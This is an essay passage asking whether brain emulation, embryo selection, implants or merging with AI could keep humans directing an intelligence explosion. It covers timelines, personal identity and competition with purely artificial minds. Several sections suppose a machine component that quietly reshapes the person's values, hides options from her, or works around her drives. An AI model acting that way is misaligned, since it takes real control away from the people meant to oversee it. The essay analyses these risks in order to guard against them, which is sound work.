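Whole brain emulation requires scanning a brain in detail and turning the scan into a working model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats these as separate problems, which it calls scanning and functionalization.

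Scientists have mapped the wiring of a roundworm with about 300 neurons and of adult fruit flies with about 140,000. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. A human brain therefore has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Researchers have mapped only pieces of the mouse brain in detail, including a part of the visual cortex described in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

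*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* explains that models of the worm now reproduce some of its behaviour, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce known activity in its circuits. Researchers have also run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons were simplified. Such a simulation isn't a copy of anybody because it doesn't reproduce a particular person's connections.

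Brain emulation is held back mostly by a lack of data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that neither computers nor algorithms are the main barrier. A wiring diagram doesn't fully show how a neuron responds to its inputs, how chemicals in the brain alter that response, or how connections change as a person learns. Researchers can find out some of this by recording living neurons, but so far they can record nearly a whole brain only in very small animals.

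Mapping a brain's wiring would alone be a vast job. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse brain by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging the brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging one in the same time would take about 60,000 microscopes.

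Mapping a human brain could become much cheaper. Mapping a single neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about one dollar by 2030. At that price, a map of a human brain would cost around $86 billion. Governments or large companies could afford this, but nobody can yet turn such a map into a working human mind.

### Choosing embryos

The most studied method of biological enhancement is embryo selection, in which parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have several embryos tested and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. The expected gain is

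gain = s × m

where s is how much the predicted scores vary among the embryos, measured as a standard deviation, and m is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average one. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, took s to be 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would gain about 11.5 points. The best of a hundred would gain about 19, so ten times as many embryos add only another seven or eight points.

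These figures assume a very good genetic test. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated an upper limit of about 9 IQ points for choosing the best of ten embryos, based on the share of differences in intelligence that common genetic variants could explain.

Neither gain would turn an average child into a great scientist, but even a small rise in average IQ would greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. If a whole generation gained 11.5 points and scores varied as much as they do now, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 80. However, this would require nearly every parent to use IVF, and Thorstad's point about Turing also applies here, since people with higher IQs aren't necessarily better at designing AI.

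Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection over several generations of embryos in a laboratory, before any child is born. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add as many as 65 points. Scientists would first need a safe way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom expected that without one, the effects of embryo selection over the next 50 years would be significant but probably not drastic.

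None of this would help researchers alive today. If parents chose an embryo in 2027, the child would not be ready for research until about 2052.

### Which would come first

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ways of making people more capable look slow in comparison.

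| Route | A milestone it has yet to reach | Likely earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AI that outperforms the best human researchers | 2027 or 2028 |
| Brain implants | Two-year results from the first patients in Neuralink's pivotal trial | End of 2028 |
| Whole brain emulation | Mapping at a dollar per neuron | About 2030 |
| Embryo selection | The first selected children start work as researchers | Early 2050s |

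The milestones differ in importance. AI that outperforms the best researchers could start an intelligence explosion, while good results from Neuralink's trial would show only that its implant is safe and useful for paralysed patients. A device that made healthy people better at research and a working human emulation would both come later.

AI forecasts could easily be wrong by several years, but they would have to be wrong by much more for enhanced people to arrive first. A deliberate delay until 2040, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would give engineers over a decade to improve implants and brain mapping, but would still be too short for embryo selection.

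Advanced AI might shorten these timescales, and to some extent it already does. Card and colleagues improved their speech decoder by switching to the kind of network that language models use. In November 2026 Paradromics announced that it would work with the chip company NVIDIA to decode brain signals in under 10 milliseconds. AI could help emulation even more. The Wellcome Trust estimated that nearly all of the cost for a mouse brain would go to people checking the tracing, which AI could largely take over. Imaging would then be the main expense, and at the same cost per unit of volume, imaging a human brain would still cost between $600 billion and $900 billion.

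Better software can't make tissue heal or children grow up faster, and doctors can't use it to find out today how an implant will perform in two years. AI could design hundreds of implants and test them in simulation, but people would still have to live with the best ones for a while before anyone knew whether they were safe. These waits, like a fixed human step in the feedback loop, wouldn't shrink as AI improved.

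AI that could remove most of the other delays could probably also do AI research without people. By the time it produced a device that let people keep up, the intelligence explosion might be well under way, with people no longer directing the machines that made the device. People could avoid this by holding back AI research while letting AI work on medicine and neuroscience, but that would require the kind of rules that many supporters of merging think are impossible to enforce.

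## Whether a merged mind would still be a human driver

Suppose engineers solve these problems in time, and a researcher joins her brain to a machine that makes her as capable as the best AI. Whether she is then driving the intelligence explosion depends on three things that people often confuse: whether she survives the merger, whether her own will still determines the decisions, and whether the human part of her makes any difference to the process. She might survive only as a passive beneficiary, or she might die in the merger and leave a copy that decides as she would have.

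### Surviving the change

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. They might do it gradually, with tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place. Or a machine might freeze the brain, destroy it by scanning it layer by layer, and load the result into a computer.

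It isn't obvious that a merged mind would be conscious, but Chalmers argues that consciousness would probably remain if a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with perfect substitutes. The person would behave exactly as before and still claim to be conscious. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have to end it. If it faded, the person would at some point be barely conscious while insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe.

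Schneider, a philosopher who is more doubtful about merging, proposes a test, described in *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020). Doctors would put a chip in a part of the brain responsible for consciousness and see whether the patient reported losing any experience. This could expose a bad chip. But a chip that imitated the old tissue perfectly would produce the same reports whether or not the patient was still conscious, so the test can't settle the case Chalmers describes.

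A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers gives an argument on each side, using a man called Dave. In the argument for survival, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month. He seems to survive each operation, and therefore all hundred. Anyone who disagrees has to say which operation killed him. Schneider, quoted in TNW (2019), asks whether the limit would be 15 percent or 75, and says any choice seems arbitrary.

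On the other side, suppose that a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it. The original Dave gets up and goes home, and the copy in the computer seems to be a different person. It is hard to see why killing the original would make the copy Dave. Chalmers is fairly confident that people could survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to copy it. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed their body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31 percent thought the person would die.

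In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues that a person could survive gradual replacement of the brain but not scanning and copying. Critics had objected that the speed of replacement can't matter, because any speed limit would be as arbitrary as Schneider's percentages. Weber replies that survival depends on causation, not speed. A tree persists because its state today largely produces its state tomorrow, and a tree whose cells were all swapped at once would be a new tree. Gradual replacement preserves most of these causal links within the brain, while scanning and copying breaks them. This explains why the two methods seem so different, though there would be borderline cases between them.

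Schneider thinks even the gradual method could be fatal. She imagines a shop that sells "Merge", a package that moves all a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person is essentially their brain, the customer dies at some point during those years, and nobody notices because the system that remains has all the customer's memories and sincerely claims to be them. She calls this "brain drain" in Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*.

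On the alternative view, a person is a pattern, like a program that could run on different computers. Schneider objects in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) that two copies could have the same pattern but can't both be the same person. Her example is Jake Sullivan, a character in a novel who pays to have his mind transferred to an android. He climbs out of the scanner still in his dying body and realises that the android will enjoy the long life he paid for. Schneider suggests that survival also requires a continuous path through space and time, which Jake's android doesn't have.

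That requirement rules out copying, but it doesn't rule out replacing neurons inside a person's head. Her case against gradual replacement therefore depends on the view that a person is their brain. Turner and Schneider don't claim to know that this view is true. They recommend "metaphysical humility", which in practice means adding devices to healthy brain tissue rather than replacing it. This is good advice for someone who wants to stay alive, but it leaves a slow biological brain in the system, which Chalmers expects to be the obstacle to keeping up.

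#### Whether identity matters

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit argues that people worry about the wrong thing. He imagines that all his brain cells have a fatal defect and that surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. They could replace a hundredth of his brain in each of a hundred operations, or they could remove the whole brain before inserting any new cells. Many people would say that he survives in the first case and dies in the second. Yet both end with the same cells in the same arrangement, and only the order of the surgeons' work differs. Parfit thinks this difference is too trivial to matter as much as life and death.

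He also imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that each half works well enough on its own. If only one transplant succeeds, he survives as that person. If both succeed, he can't be both people, since they are two and he was one. But his relation to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other had died. Parfit concludes that survival matters mainly because of psychological continuity, the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and someone later.

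The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that small facts can be important because of what they add up to, so the order of the surgery might matter because it determines whether Parfit lives. Parfit answered that once we know everything that will happen to the cells and the mind, whether to call the result "Parfit" is a question about words. This is persuasive only if there is nothing more to a person than such facts, which someone who believes in souls, for example, will deny.

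Parfit's view applies better to who is driving than to whether to have the operation. If an upload has the researcher's knowledge, values and judgement, it will steer an AI project in the same direction whether or not it is really her. But whether it is really her matters to her decision to have the operation, because she could die if it isn't.

Identity still matters for deciding who has authority. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is something abstract, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book has many copies. If every copy of a company's director had a seat on the board, the director could outvote everyone else by buying more computers. A society with uploads would need a rule about how many votes one person's copies get, even if philosophers never agreed on which copy was the original.

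### Whose will decides

If the machine is part of the researcher's mind, then its ideas are also hers. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that something outside the skull can be part of a mind. Its example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook contains some of Otto's beliefs because it does the same job as memory.

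The argument applies only to notebooks used the way Otto uses his. He always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, trusts it without checking, and put the information there because he had consciously accepted it. Gertler, a critic of the argument, separates the claim about beliefs from a claim about mental processing, under which a calculator that someone always carries and uses could be part of their thinking. An AI attached to the brain could both store beliefs and carry out mental processing, and it would be much easier to reach than a notebook.

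Turner and Schneider point out that if a device is part of a person's mind, relying on it isn't relying on something external, so it could make the person more autonomous. But Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself. In Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, a short story about him, his nephew gives him a laptop with a search program. Otto might trust the laptop as readily as the notebook, but whoever controls the program can affect what he remembers. An AI that produces its own conclusions is even less like Otto's notebook, because the person never accepted those conclusions before the machine supplied them.

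Suppose now that the researcher's machine part proposes every option, and she agrees every time. This isn't enough to show that she has stopped deciding. People don't choose which ideas occur to them, and someone with good instincts may follow them nearly always. What matters is why she agrees:

- The machine has learned what she cares about and offers only plans she would approve on reflection. If it offered a bad one, she would refuse.
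- She accepts whatever it proposes, because she can't follow the reasoning or has stopped trying.
- The machine has gradually changed what she wants, so that she now sincerely wants whatever it proposes.

The researcher decides in the first case and not in the second. Someone could tell the two apart by occasionally slipping in a plan she ought to reject, like the deliberate fault in the hypothetical laboratory. The third case is harder, because she might reject the planted plan by new standards that came from the machine.

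If a person merged with a machine changes her mind, the change isn't suspicious just because the machine prompted it. If the machine showed her that a safety method she liked didn't work, she should stop favoring it. Disconnecting her for a while would test whether she still accepted the reasons for the change. Some might be too complicated for an unaided brain, but she would need to understand at least the main ones and be able to question the rest. If she couldn't remember why she had changed her mind, or found the reasons unconvincing, that would suggest that the machine had altered her views without persuading her.

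A veto also gives a researcher no power over plans the machine never mentions. If she can refuse any of five ways to build a more powerful model, but never hears that she could wait a year, she has less control than her veto suggests. To decide the direction, she has to be able to ask for other options and get an honest answer.

The story the researcher tells about her life raises a similar problem. On the narrative view in philosophy, people partly create themselves by interpreting their past and connecting it to what they do next. Turner and Schneider worry that devices which record a person's life and organise it into a story could make that story biographical instead of autobiographical. If the machine part also explained the researcher's decisions to her afterwards, she might feel that she had made them when she hadn't.

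### A brain that stays the same

Suppose the researcher's brain and machine part start with equal computing capacity, and the machine part's capacity doubles each year while the brain's stays the same. At first they face 100 important decisions a day, and the brain has time to consider them all. The number of decisions then grows in proportion to the machine part's capacity.

| Years after merging | Brain's share of computing | Decisions a day | Share the brain can consider |
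|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 3,200 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 102,000 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about one millionth | about 105 million | about one millionth |

After ten years, removing the brain would reduce the merged being's computing capacity by only a thousandth. If the brain contributed only computing, it would no longer affect the pace. But the ten staff in the hypothetical laboratory were also about a thousandth of the workforce, and they set the direction by picking projects. The brain could also set the direction if its hundred decisions a day were the right ones, such as which aims to pursue and which risks to take. Someone or something has to pick those hundred from 102,000, though, and only the machine part has time to look at them all.

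The result of the removal test depends on what replaces the brain. If a device that approved everything would lead to the same research, the brain adds only a formal approval. If that device would do worse than the researcher, but a list of the values she held on the day she merged would do just as well, then she set the direction ten years ago and doesn't affect it now.

A third substitute is a model of the researcher that predicts what she would decide. If it were always right, it could replace her for a day without changing any decisions. But she might learn something tomorrow that changed her mind, and the model would then need updating to stay accurate. She remains a driver as long as the system treats the prediction as a guess and follows her actual decision when the two differ, but the model replaces her as driver if the system overrules her because the predictions are usually right.

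If the machine part of an extended mind is as much the researcher as her brain is, the test should remove both, and then she obviously makes an enormous difference. But calling the whole system "her" doesn't make its aims human. We would still have to find out whether that difference reflects anything she wants.

#### Agar's objections

The philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that human values would last. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he opposes radical enhancement, which raises people's abilities far above current human limits. He thinks some of what people value is valuable to them because they are human. Beings with vastly greater abilities might not care about the same experiences and relationships, and someone who became one would lose things that are valuable to humans.

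Agar also treats uploading as a bad bet. If computers can't have minds, people who upload themselves die. If they can, uploading brings great benefits, but by the time it works, medicine may well offer a long and healthy life without the risk. This argument is strong for someone who mainly wants to live longer, but weaker for someone who uploads to keep people in charge of an intelligence explosion, because a healthier brain wouldn't help much with that.

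The objection about values is more serious here. If Agar is right, a merged being could survive, make its own decisions and have a huge influence, and still not steer towards anything its human part originally wanted.

One reply is that the part of a system that sets its goals can steer it while doing very little of its computing. The hypothalamus, which helps to produce hunger and thirst, weighs about four grams, or 0.3 percent of the brain, yet a good deal of the activity in the much larger cortex goes toward getting food and drink. In a merged mind, the biological brain could similarly supply the desires while a far larger machine worked out how to satisfy them.

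The example also shows how such an arrangement can fail. People use diets and appetite-suppressing drugs to overcome hunger, and contraception to separate sex from reproduction. In these cases the more capable part of the mind has found ways around drives it would rather not obey. A machine part thousands of times as capable as the brain could presumably get around the brain's drives much more effectively, unless it shared the brain's aims. Merging would therefore still leave the alignment problem to be solved, with part of it inside the person.

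Gradual change doesn't solve this either. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before. But suppose each month's upgrade replaces 2 percent of the researcher's remaining original values. She would hardly notice any single upgrade, yet after ten years only about 9 percent of those values would be left. Ordinary people also change a lot in ten years, and we still consider a 40-year-old in charge of their own life even if they no longer want what they wanted at 30. That comparison is much less reassuring if the researcher's values changed because of whatever made the machine part faster, rather than through her own experience and reflection.

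### Competing with minds that have no human part

A merged being could keep its human values and still lose influence to purely artificial systems. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition could eliminate what people value even if technology kept advancing. He imagines uploaded minds that hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules that perform them more efficiently. The eventual result might be an extremely productive economy in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, minds that spend time on play, art and friendship lose out to minds that only work.

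A merged mind could lose its biological brain first. Schneider adds in Horgan's interview that if chips can't support consciousness, people may be limited in how far they can enhance themselves, because they would have to keep enough of their brains to stay conscious. Artificial systems wouldn't have that limit.

How much the human part would handicap a merged being depends on whether it causes a one-time loss of resources or slows growth. Suppose a merged being and an artificial system start out equal. If keeping a brain takes 5 percent of the merged being's resources but both grow at the same rate, the merged being will always be 95 percent as large as its rival. If instead the artificial system doubles every year and the merged being grows by 90 percent a year because it sometimes waits for its brain, the artificial system will be 1.7 times as large after 10 years and 13 times as large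 after 50.

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman gives a reason to be more optimistic than Bostrom's scenarios suggest. Minds that care about happiness could compete just as hard as minds that don't, then spend resources on what they value after the competition is over. Caring about happiness could then put them at little disadvantage, because they wouldn't have to spend resources on it while they were growing.

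For a merged being, though, postponing means consulting the brain later. The person would have to let the machine part compete alone, using aims set beforehand, and hope to regain control at the end. This is delegation, so the machine part would have to keep those aims through the whole explosion, as any other delegated system would. Consulting the human part more often would probably make the merged being's decisions more human, but would also put it further behind.

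Bostrom's answer is to control the competition. He thinks this would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. This authority could tax or restrict the minds that would otherwise win, so that remaining the kind of being people value would be an advantage. It might reserve a share of the world's computing power for merged people, or require human participation in any system that trains new models.

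These protections resemble the limits on AI that McConaghy and other supporters of merging think no one can enforce. If an authority could enforce the protections, it could also protect people who hadn't merged. Merging would then no longer be an alternative to rules, but it would still be useful, because people who understood more could make better use of the time and authority the rules gave them.

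A faster artificial system also wouldn't necessarily outcompete a merged mind. Laws already let people own companies whose work they don't understand, and a merged being that controlled most of the chips could hold off cleverer rivals for a while. Competition could end early if one merged group got far enough ahead to stop everyone else. That would protect the group's human part from competitors but leave all other people dependent on the group's goodwill.

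### When a merged being would count as a human driver

A merged being would have to meet five conditions to be a human driver of an intelligence explosion:

1. **Its aims come from a person.** The being's present aims developed from those of a particular person, through changes which that person could understand and had a real chance to reject.
2. **The person can judge.** They understand enough of the important choices to notice a bad one, including one that somebody has planted as a test.
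3. **The person can say no.** They can refuse, ask for other options or disconnect, and the machine part obeys without first changing what they want.
4. **Their judgement makes a difference.** Replacing it with automatic approval, or with a fixed list of their old preferences, would change the pace, direction or stopping point.
5. **The being has enough influence.** Faster systems haven't made its decisions irrelevant to the explosion.

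None of these conditions requires a biological brain, so an upload could meet them all if it continued the original person's character and judgement closely enough, even if that person had died in the scanner. Someone who thinks that only a biological human can be a human driver would have to explain why neurons matter to steering if an upload would make the same decisions as the original person, for the same reasons.

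The conditions exclude an AI that only learned about human values from books, because its aims didn't develop from any particular person's. Such an AI might serve people extremely well, but they would be passive beneficiaries of its alignment. People would also be passive beneficiaries if a merged being became powerful by ignoring its human part, no matter how much of its memory came from someone who was once human.

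Arbaugh, the first Neuralink patient, easily meets the conditions about aims, judgement and refusal when he plays chess with his implant. He doesn't meet the last condition, because moving a cursor gives him no special influence over AI research.
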